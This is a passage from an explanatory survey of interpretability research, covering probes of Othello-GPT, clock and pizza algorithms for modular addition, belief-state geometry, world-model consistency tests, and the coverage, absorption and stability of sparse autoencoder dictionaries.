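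They also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a copy in which the names of the squares were scrambled. The probe directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. After a rotation of each layer's activations, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 when the researchers rotated random directions to match as closely as possible. The network had learned the same board twice, up to a rotation. The theorem about linear maps gives us reason to hope for such a result, but it doesn't cover this case because it concerns models that make the same predictions about the same data.

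So far, the recovered ontology is a list: three labels for each of 64 squares, or 192 directions. The list doesn't show that D4 is next to D5, or that "D4 is mine" has anything in common with "D5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for these relations with a different kind of probe. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each label, and turns the activation into a matrix $B$ that links them. The score for "square $s$ has label $c$" is

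$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. The square vectors lie on a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns are visible. When the researchers replaced one label with another inside $B$, the network's predictions changed as the rules require.

This is some progress towards a holistic account, but the accuracy alone doesn't show much. With 64 numbers per square, a probe of this form could copy any set of linear probes, because each square could have a number to itself. This one needs 52, which is only a modest saving. The layout of the squares is more interesting, because the probe's training labels don't include which squares are neighbours. But when Li and colleagues plotted their own probes, they saw a jumbled version of the grid even for an untrained network. Some of the layout may come from patterns in the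 games rather than from anything the network learned.

### How the network uses the board

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer of Othello-GPT than the whole board. This shouldn't happen if the network works out the board first and then picks legal moves from it. Near the end, the network sometimes never gets the whole board right. By then, an empty square is very likely to be a legal move, so the network may use a shortcut. It still uses the board, because changing a disc in its representation of the board late in the game changes its predictions correctly, with 0.11 mistakes compared with 1.99 without the change.

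The network also becomes less reliable as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to about 7% by move 58.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each neuron with short logical rules, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". In layer 5, such rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons whose rules matched one way of making a square legal. The network's probability for that square fell nearly twice as much when the square was legal in that way as when it was legal for a different reason, so the rules describe something the network uses. But the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in only 29% of cases, which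 suggests that other mechanisms also contribute.

Finding the board made this research possible, because the rules are stated in terms of "mine", "theirs" and "empty". That supports looking for concepts early. But several years after researchers found the board, more than half of the neurons in this layer still have no accurate short description. Some may depend on longer rules, and others may not follow rules at all.

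### One encoding and two ways to add

Modular addition gives a cleaner example of the gap between concepts and algorithms. It works like adding hours on a clock, where the count starts again from 0 at 12, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, another 2023 paper led by Nanda, examined a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113.

The network turned each number $a$ into a point on a circle, with coordinates

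$$(\cos wa,\ \sin wa), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

Here $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. The network used several circles with different values of $k$. To add two numbers, it combined their coordinates using identities from school trigonometry, such as

$$\cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$$

The result is the point for $a + b$. For each circle, the network then gave each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly $\cos w(a + b - c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Wrong answers close to the sum on one circle also score well there, but they are usually further away on another circle, so the correct sum has the highest total score.

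*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock algorithm and describes a second one that starts from the same circles. The pizza algorithm doesn't add the angles. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1, here are three pairs that add up to 4 modulo 12:

| Pair | Direction of midpoint from centre | Distance from centre |
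|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 6 and 10 | 8 o'clock | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | none | 0 |

2 o'clock and 8 o'clock are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on this line, and pairs with other sums have their own lines, like the cuts across a pizza. The network can therefore determine the sum from the line without using which side of the centre the midpoint is on, and ReLU layers can easily discard that information.

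The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the exact centre, which lies on every line, so this circle gives no answer for that pair. We can see the same weakness in the scores that the two algorithms give to an answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A network that uses the pizza algorithm should give weaker scores when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, and rely on its other circles for those pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. Networks that had to give both inputs equal attention behaved as if they used the pizza algorithm, and networks that could adjust their attention behaved more like the clock algorithm. Some networks seemed to run several algorithms at once.

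So knowing how a network encodes its inputs doesn't tell us which algorithm it uses. The circles are arguably only part of the ontology, because the clock algorithm also uses a concept of the sum's position, and the pizza algorithm uses a concept of the midpoint. A complete list of the concepts at every stage would tell us the algorithm. But the researchers found these intermediate concepts by studying what the network does to the circles, so they couldn't have completed the list before starting on the algorithm.

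*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks learn the same algorithm, and that the difference disappears when researchers study all the neurons for a circle together. If so, "clock" and "pizza" may be poor categories for trained networks, but the two formulas would still show that one encoding allows more than one algorithm.

### Belief states

In Othello, the list of moves determines the board exactly. Usually, though, a predictor's observations don't fully determine the state of the world, so it has to assign probabilities to the possible states. These probabilities make up its *belief state*.

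Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a fair coin flip. An observer sees the digits but doesn't know where in the cycle the machine started. This is a *hidden Markov process*, meaning the machine's next step depends only on its current state, which the observer can't see.

If the first digit is 0, the machine may have been at the first step, which always prints 0, or at the coin flip, which does so half the time. The first explanation is twice as likely. The observer should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to the machine being about to print 1, and 1/3 to its being about to print 0. Here are the beliefs after a few sequences:

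| Digits so far | About to print 0 | About to print 1 | About to flip | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The three probabilities always add up to 1, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. An observer who reaches a corner stays certain. Only seven points can occur: the first four in the table and the three corners. We can work this out without training a network.

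Shai and colleagues (2024) used the same approach in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. In one of their processes, an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state, and the possible beliefs about it form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. They calculated these beliefs, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol, and fitted a linear map to the beliefs from the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer. The fractal appeared in the mapped activations and became clearer as training progressed.

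A belief contains more information than the prediction of the next digit. In the table, three beliefs make 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But after 01 the machine is about to flip the coin, so the digit after next must be 0, while the other two beliefs leave that digit uncertain. A network that stored only its next prediction would not distinguish the three. Shai and colleagues tested whether a transformer distinguishes such beliefs, using a process that prints two random digits followed by their XOR. The transformer represented beliefs differently even when they gave the same next prediction, although the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see the difference.

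These experiments test an ontology as a whole, because the theory predicted every state and how all the states would be arranged, whereas the Othello researchers trained a probe for each square. The fitted linear map can stretch or tilt the triangle, but it couldn't easily create a fractal from activations that contained nothing like one. Later work that Cao and colleagues summarise suggests that the network builds the pattern by adding up a small correction from each earlier symbol.

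The original processes had only a handful of hidden states. A world with many parts is much harder to represent, because the number of combinations multiplies with each part. Five parts with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ combinations, so a belief about all of them takes 242 numbers (the last probability follows from the rest). If the parts are independent, though, the predictor can keep a separate belief about each one without losing any information. That takes two numbers per part, or ten in total.

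*Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), a later paper from Shai's group, tested which of these forms networks use. When the parts were independent, the transformers stored the separate beliefs in perpendicular subspaces of activation space. They also tended to use separate beliefs early in training when the parts weren't quite independent, even though this made their predictions worse. If large models have the same tendency, researchers could study their concepts a few at a time. But each belief in these experiments took up several dimensions, so a method that looks for one direction per concept could split it up.

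### Whether a model merges and separates the right states

A network can contain a readable state and still not use it consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Keyon Vafa and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Myhill–Nerode equivalence to test for consistency through the model's behaviour. It checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories exactly when those histories lead to the same state.

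Checking that each next step is legal is a much weaker test. In Connect Four, players can drop a disc into any of seven columns that isn't full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make only legal moves until a column filled up.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys in New York, written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. When the training routes were the shortest ones, almost every turn the model produced was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from its activations. Yet the model often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same intersection. The researchers used its routes to reconstruct the street map it seemed to follow, and this map included streets that don't exist, some of which passed over other streets. When they forced a detour at 1% of turns, the share of journeys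 the model completed correctly fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. Detours reduced this share much less for a model trained on random journeys.

Othello shows the same pattern. Cao and colleagues recount that a network trained on random games passed Vafa's tests much better than one trained on championship games. The championship network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. Yet when Li and colleagues trained probes on a championship network, the probes got only 9.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, so being able to recover most of the board from a network did not guarantee that it would treat identical boards alike.

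Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model is deliberately about what is inside a network, not how well it performs. By that definition, the taxi model could contain a partial map and use it some of the time. Vafa's tests can't rule this out because they measure only the model's outputs. But they do show that anyone who relied on the probe alone would have overestimated how well the model could handle a closed street.

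In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues tested what a trained model learns easily from further training. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravity explains all these orbits with one formula for the force between two bodies. The researchers gave the model a little extra training to predict these forces, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula they found didn't resemble Newton's law, and it differed between sets of solar systems.

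In a similar test, Othello networks given extra training on a new task tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently. This can be true even though the linear probes were 99% accurate, because the activations may contain the full board while the extra training makes more use of a simpler concept, the set of legal next moves.

The orbit model could still have had coherent concepts despite these results. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses before Newton was born, without a law of gravitational force. A model with concepts like Kepler's could predict orbits well and then struggle to learn about forces, just as the adder in number scrabble can play perfectly but struggle to say which moves are next to each other. The extra training also changes the weights, so it tests what the network can readily learn and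 gives only indirect evidence of which concepts it had before.

### What small worlds cannot show about large models

Experiments on small networks can prove that training on sequences sometimes produces an orderly representation of the world that generated them, but they can't show how often this happens in a large language model. Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions at each layer, and using two for each of the board's 64 squares would take up 128. It has room for this because it has only one task. A language model might need a board state for only a few of the texts it reads, so a set of rough shortcuts may be a better use of its limited space.

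The cleanest results also come from the least realistic data. Random games and random journeys visit a huge variety of states, so shortcuts that work only in common situations often fail. Human writing is more like championship games, because people choose what to write for a purpose and leave out most of what they could have written. But language models are trained on far more varied data than the championship network's roughly 140,000 games, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

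In a small world, researchers also know what to look for. There are only a few sensible ways to describe an Othello board, and the first team still picked one that the network didn't use. For a concept such as trust or danger, nobody could list all the alternatives. A probe with a hidden layer might find the concept without showing that the network represents something simpler.

A probe's score is also harder to interpret when the world isn't fully known. In Othello, the moves determine the board, so a perfect score is possible and the baseline is easy to define. Garg applied the same kind of check to a well-known claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. For places around the world, the spelling of a name alone predicts 61% of the variation in coordinates, and the model's activations add a good deal to that. For places in New York City, spelling predicts 33%, while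 the published probes reach 22% for a smaller version of the model and 36% for a larger one. Those scores don't show whether the probes are reading a map of the city or clues in the names, such as boroughs and street numbers.

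## Concept dictionaries extracted from large language models

Researchers have relied on sparse autoencoders because these don't need labels, which don't exist for most of what a language model has learned. They have extracted dictionaries from models of many sizes, but disagree about whether the entries are the model's concepts.

### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, began with a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, roughly the simplest language model that nobody could explain. They recorded 8 billion of that layer's activations and used them to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 entries closely and argued that its typical entry was interpretable.

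The team had first tried to train networks with readable neurons by letting very few neurons be active at once. A small calculation shows why this failed. Suppose that every text contains exactly one of four equally common features, that each feature predicts a different next token, and that the network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly but otherwise gives each of the other three tokens a probability of one third, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always gives two tokens a probability of one half each, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition. So the team trained the network normally and split up its activations afterwards.

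They deliberately used a fairly weak method for this, because a more powerful algorithm might extract features that the network cannot, much as flexible alignment maps can find algorithms that a network doesn't run. An autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the network's own layers, so the network could plausibly extract whatever features the encoder extracts.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. Anthropic also released a version of Claude in which it had amplified the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This showed that the entry affected the model's behaviour, but one entry is not evidence of how much of the model a dictionary covers.

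### What the dictionaries leave out

The usual way to measure completeness is to see how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 small. These are the results for five of them:

| Entries | Active at once (average) | Squared error | Loss recovered |
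|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the network's real activation with the reconstruction. A score of 0% means the network then predicts text as badly as it would with the layer's activations set to zero, and 100% means it predicts as well as before.

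The 98% score overstates how complete the dictionary is, because the baseline is setting a whole layer to zero, which does enormous damage. The squared error is less favorable. Doubling the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 entries lowered the error by 0.50, while the last doubling, which added 49,152 entries, lowered it by only 0.07.

Some of the error comes from concepts the dictionary lacks. The dictionary with 1,536 entries has an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 entries has nothing similar. On text where the "make sure" entry is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern, on average, across the 657 entries in the larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in the smaller one.

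They also tested such entries directly by *stitching*, or copying an entry from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A better reconstruction means the entry adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a worse one means the information was already there and is now counted twice. Entries that pointed in a new direction tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were missing some concepts altogether, as well as describing others too coarsely.

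But we can't tell from the size of the error how many concepts are missing, because a dictionary could have a small average error and still lack thousands of rare ones. Suppose a concept appears in one token in a million, and leaving it out adds 100 to the squared error on that token. The omission then adds 0.0001 to the average squared error, and a thousand such omissions together add 0.1.

Nor are the missing concepts likely to be a random selection. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, which they call atoms. They prove that a well-trained dictionary then recovers the most common atoms first. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the total of these shares for all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. Under some conditions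 on the data, a dictionary with $m$ entries recovers atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \geq C \cdot T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. In other words, an atom is safe if it's common enough compared with all the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. The guarantee is weak in practice. If the second most common atom appears a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and so on, the number of atoms it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share.

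This is worrying for anyone auditing a model, because a concept that matters only in an emergency may be rare in ordinary text and would then be among the last to get a dictionary entry. A larger dictionary should help. Training the dictionary on texts in which the concept is common should also help, but someone must first suspect that the concept exists.

Nobody knows how many concepts remain to be found. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the dictionaries covered at most about 3% of the concepts. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at a billion, so it is best treated as an informed guess. The 3% figure also depends on each dictionary entry being one concept, and there is good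 evidence against that.

### Entries that split, merge and absorb one another

Bricken and colleagues found that an entry in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues recount the example of an entry that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into three entries, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

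Entries also merge, as well as split. Splitting alone would be a minor problem, since people also divide broad concepts into narrower ones. With merging, a large dictionary for the earlier example of three colours and three shapes could have nine entries such as "red circle" instead of six, one for each colour and shape. Leask and colleagues found merged entries in practice, each similar to several entries of a smaller dictionary.

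To split such entries into parts, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 entries. This *meta-autoencoder* had only 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The entry for rugby included sports, references to Ireland, and words starting with R. To check whether these decompositions made sense, they gave a language model the descriptions of an entry's parts and asked it to pick the matching entry from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

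The meta-autoencoder explained about 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts don't fully account for a direction like "Einstein". As Grindrod argued, being able to rebuild something from parts also doesn't show that its meaning comes from them. Still, the result shows that one can't count a model's concepts by counting dictionary entries, because a larger dictionary may contain many combinations of entries that a smaller one already had.

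Peng and colleagues instead interpret the entries of small dictionaries as "molecules", made up of entries from larger dictionaries that are closer to atoms. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers so that texts can be compared. In a dictionary with 4,096 entries, one entry responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could approximate its direction as a mixture of several entries from the largest dictionary, each with a narrower meaning.

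One team explains large dictionaries in terms of small ones, and the other does the reverse. The algebra alone doesn't determine which is right, since a direction in either dictionary may be close to a sum of directions in the other. Peng and colleagues give a theoretical argument that there is a right answer. For example, someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine that word with another meaning "without the pavement". They would still need two words, and separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be simpler.

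The theorem behind this example assumes that an exact dictionary of atoms exists, that each input uses at most $K$ of them, and that the atoms occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely. Under these conditions, any smaller dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least $2K$ entries on some inputs. Coloured shapes don't occur in every combination, because no shape is red and green all over. If every colour and shape also has a fixed strength, nine combined entries can rebuild every activation with one active entry instead of two. Whether merged entries are a mistake or a reasonable description therefore depends on how varied the model's activations are.

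*Absorption*, the effect behind Grindrod's category of women's names other than Lily, is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use entries as detectors. Chanin and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a network represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "lion", the activation is the sum of both. A dictionary with an entry for each direction needs both entries at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2. A second dictionary, whose "lion" entry points halfway between the two directions, can rebuild the activation with that entry alone, at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty favours the second dictionary. Its "starts with L" entry is then active on "lamp" and "ladder" but not on "lion".

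Peng and colleagues saw this happen with the letter A. The table shows how often an entry was active on inputs beginning with each pair of letters:

| Dictionary | Entry | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 entries | starts with A | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 entries | starts with A | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 entries | starts with AB | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 entries | starts with AP | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
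| 2,048 entries | starts with AS | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, the general entry mostly fails to activate on inputs that have a specific entry. A researcher who labelled it "starts with A" after looking at a few examples would not expect these gaps. Similarly, an entry for deception could fail to activate on one common kind of lie because that kind has its own entry.

In the same experiment, the general entry recovered in still larger dictionaries, as the theory had predicted. The dip also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest. This suggests that splitting and absorption come mainly from forcing dictionaries to describe each input with too few entries.

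Another remedy is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder trains nested sets of entries, the smallest containing only the first few, so that each set reconstructs the activation as well as it can on its own. This should reduce absorption, because the smallest set has to work without the more specific entries that come later, which favors keeping general concepts whole. However, someone still has to choose the sizes of the sets.

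Hierarchy also limits what any dictionary can recover. Whenever "potato" is active, "food" is active too. Let $a_f$ and $a_p$ be their directions, and $z_f$ and $z_p$ their strengths. Then for any positive number $\lambda$,

$$z_f a_f + z_p a_p = (z_f + \lambda z_p)\,a_f + z_p\,(a_p - \lambda a_f)$$

The right-hand side uses a different direction for "potato", yet it produces the same activation with the same two entries active. Peng and colleagues therefore promise only to find *when* each concept is active, not its exact direction. That is enough for monitoring a model, but someone who adds the "potato" direction to an activation can't be sure how much "food" they are adding with it.

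### When two runs give two dictionaries

If a dictionary's entries are the model's concepts, training a second dictionary on the same model should produce the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on a layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 entries, on the same text in the same order, changing only the random values from which training started.

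An algorithm then paired each entry in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other. An entry counted as shared if the pairing was the same for the encoder and the decoder, and if both pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of entries were shared. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, 30% were shared.

Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these "orphans" were poorly defined, but some had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another dictionary responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A researcher who trained only one dictionary would have missed one or the other.

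Agreement depends on the method. Older autoencoders, which use ReLU and a sparsity penalty, agreed more than those that keep only the $K$ largest entries. Larger dictionaries agreed less, and longer training increased agreement. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that a model "truly" uses.

Training on more data can make an autoencoder's dictionary entries more stable. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matching entries rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million. But the small dictionaries already rebuilt the activations almost as well as the large one, so a researcher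 who tracked only the loss would have stopped training long before the entries stabilized.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the entries will agree given enough data, as long as training finds the best possible dictionary and there is only one. The second condition is disputed. If several dictionaries are equally good, the theorem gives no reason to expect agreement, however much data there is.

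Another reply is that the runs may agree more than they seem to. If nothing in the data favours one pair of axes in a plane over another, as with the Gaussian causes, two runs could find the same plane and still share no entries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary of this line of work, the unstable entries in real dictionaries also cluster in regions that different runs share, and they contribute little to reconstruction or prediction.

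If this is the main cause of the disagreement, researchers should treat the region as the unit rather than ask which entries inside it are correct. But that would weaken the case for an itemised list, because finding a plane that holds 20 concepts doesn't identify the concepts.

Peng and colleagues report the most optimistic results. About 70% of the entries in their 4,096-entry dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. More common entries were more likely to have these matches, as their theory predicts. When they trained 16,384-entry dictionaries on different collections of text, such as one built from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of the entries matched. With principal component analysis, at most 15% matched, and the median was 1%.

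These results contradict Paulo and Belrose less directly than the percentages suggest. Peng and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test. They studied one vector for each text, whereas the earlier study examined the internals of models that process one token at a time. Also, 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 entries, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The experiments are good evidence that dictionaries have a stable core of common concepts, but they don't show how much of the remaining 98%, where the rare concepts would be, is stable.

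### Concepts that are curves

Some of the disagreement may come from looking for separate directions where the model represents a concept as a curve or surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for days of the week, ages, temperatures, colours and years, among others. The shapes seem to affect the model's predictions, which changed smoothly when the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average position of "Wednesday" to that of "Thursday".

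Suppose the months lie on a circle like the hours on a clock, with January at 12 o'clock. Three dictionary entries, pointing at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, are enough to rebuild every month. March, at 2 o'clock, would use the entries at 12 and 4, each at full strength, for a penalty of 2. If the dictionary has enough entries, each month can have its own, and March then uses one entry at full strength for a penalty of 1. Twelve separate entries now represent the circle, and nothing in the list shows that March is next to April.

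Bhalla and colleagues call the solution *capture* when a small group of entries spans the whole shape, and *tiling* when each entry covers only a part. In *dilution*, a mixture of the two, many overlapping entries are active at once and no small group spans the whole shape.

The researchers tested five kinds of autoencoder on Llama, including the Matryoshka type, and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations. For each shape, they added dictionary entries one at a time, always choosing the one that improved the reconstruction most, and measured how much of the shape the chosen entries could rebuild. A compact solution would need only about as many entries as the shape has dimensions. The dictionaries needed many more on average, so they were in the diluted state. For the curve representing years, most dictionaries had some entries that became active every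 ten years, because they responded to a particular final digit, and others that carried information about the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues propose that this could explain part of the disagreement between runs, because a curve can be tiled in many equally good ways. One run might have an entry centred on 1985, and another might have entries for 1983 and 1987. They propose that it could also explain why steering with a single entry often works badly, since moving along a straight line soon leaves the curve. Neither explanation accounts for an orphan with a narrow meaning unrelated to any graded quantity, like the one for court citations.

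To find the curves in an existing dictionary, researchers have to work out which entries belong together. The obvious method is to group entries with similar directions, but two entries on opposite sides of a circle, or at right angles on it, don't have similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues looked instead at which entries are active together. They used the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

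$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if entry $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $h_i$ accounts for how often the entry is active overall. The number $J_{ij}$ is positive if entries $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together, after accounting for the other entries, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Entries tend to be active together in a captured circle and one at a time in a tiled one, where "March" and "April", for example, have a strong negative link. A strong link of either sign suggests that the two entries describe the same thing.

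The method recovered the groups for temperature, colours and political bias without being told about them. It also found a shape that the researchers hadn't been looking for, which represented how much error or imprecision there is in a scientific measurement. This is encouraging for a method meant to find unfamiliar concepts. But the comparison that favoured this method over others used only three known shapes, with three entries from each. Bhalla and colleagues also describe such groupings as a workaround until there is an autoencoder designed to find shapes directly.

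### From lists to graphs

A holistic account has to describe how different concepts relate, as well as how the values of one concept relate along a curve. Several projects from 2026 try to add relations between concepts to existing dictionaries.

Peng and colleagues looked for pairs of entries in which the narrower one is active almost only when the broader one is. They found 114,762 such pairs in their largest dictionary for one of the embedding models. Some formed chains, such as food, potatoes and hash browns, or music, jazz and John Coltrane. If general entries absorbed exceptions, many of these pairs would not have turned up, so the large number of clean chains is further evidence that absorption is limited in big dictionaries.

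In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built a map of one subject, biology. They ran a biology textbook through a Gemma model that already had public dictionaries with about 65,000 entries per layer. A single sentence could activate thousands of entries, many of them for punctuation or general turns of phrase. They removed entries that were just as active on history and geology textbooks, and an automated reviewer then checked the rest against sample sentences.

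Two graphs connect the remaining entries. The first links entries that are active in the same sentences. The strength of a link is the number of sentences in which both entries are active, divided by the number in which at least one is. For example, if "lung" is active in 40 sentences, "oxygen" in 30, and both in 20, the strength is 20 / (40 + 30 − 20) = 0.4. The second graph links entries in one layer to entries in the next. It uses a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's. A further automated step labelled each link in words.

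On the first graph, different chapters of the textbook occupied different regions, and the sections on the respiratory system formed overlapping but distinct areas within one region. Some of this agreement with the textbook was built in, because the team chose which entries to keep partly by whether they were concentrated in particular chapters. The graph also reflects which ideas the textbook discusses together, so two concepts may appear side by side because the author put them in the same chapter, even if the model never uses one to work out anything about the other.

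The second graph is closer to a description of the model, because its links follow a path from one layer to the next. The links are still estimates based on which entries are active and how directions line up. The team suggests replacing these estimates with measurements of how much each entry contributes.

A single tree can't represent the cross-cutting hierarchies that Ruthenis described. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, instead use a *concept lattice*, in which an item can have more than one parent. They treat a concept as a set of examples, so "dog" can sit below both "animal" and "pet". One human concept can also correspond to several entries in the lattice, and one entry to several human concepts. So far they have tried it only on artificial data.

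### Coverage, economy and stability

Whether a dictionary has good coverage depends on what it means to cover a concept, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards. The weakest requires some entry or group of entries to be active on every example of the concept, so an entry that is always active would meet it for every concept. A stricter standard also requires the entries to separate the concept from everything else in the available data. The strictest requires this for inputs that nobody has collected yet. Absorption can make an entry fail even the weakest standard.

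Concept dictionaries seem to cover common concepts fairly well. The best dictionaries for GPT-2 preserve most of what a layer contributes to predicting ordinary text. But the share of all the network's concepts that a dictionary includes is unknown and may be very low. Each dictionary also usually covers only one place in the network.

The largest GPT-2 dictionary describes each token very economically, using about 44 of its 98,304 entries. The full list is not economical, because it can contain combinations of other entries and dozens of fragments of a single curve. Stability is reasonable for the most common entries but poor for a large share of the rest.

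Researchers can't easily improve coverage, economy and stability all at once. A larger dictionary covers more concepts, but it's less economical and, in Paulo and Belrose's experiments, less stable. Practical tests don't help much with the choice either, because very different lists of concepts can do almost equally well on them. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on 5 million activations did about as well as the one trained on 500 million at detecting a given concept from a single entry and at removing one category of information without affecting others. Yet only 2% of the entries closely matched in the case where they reported the figure.

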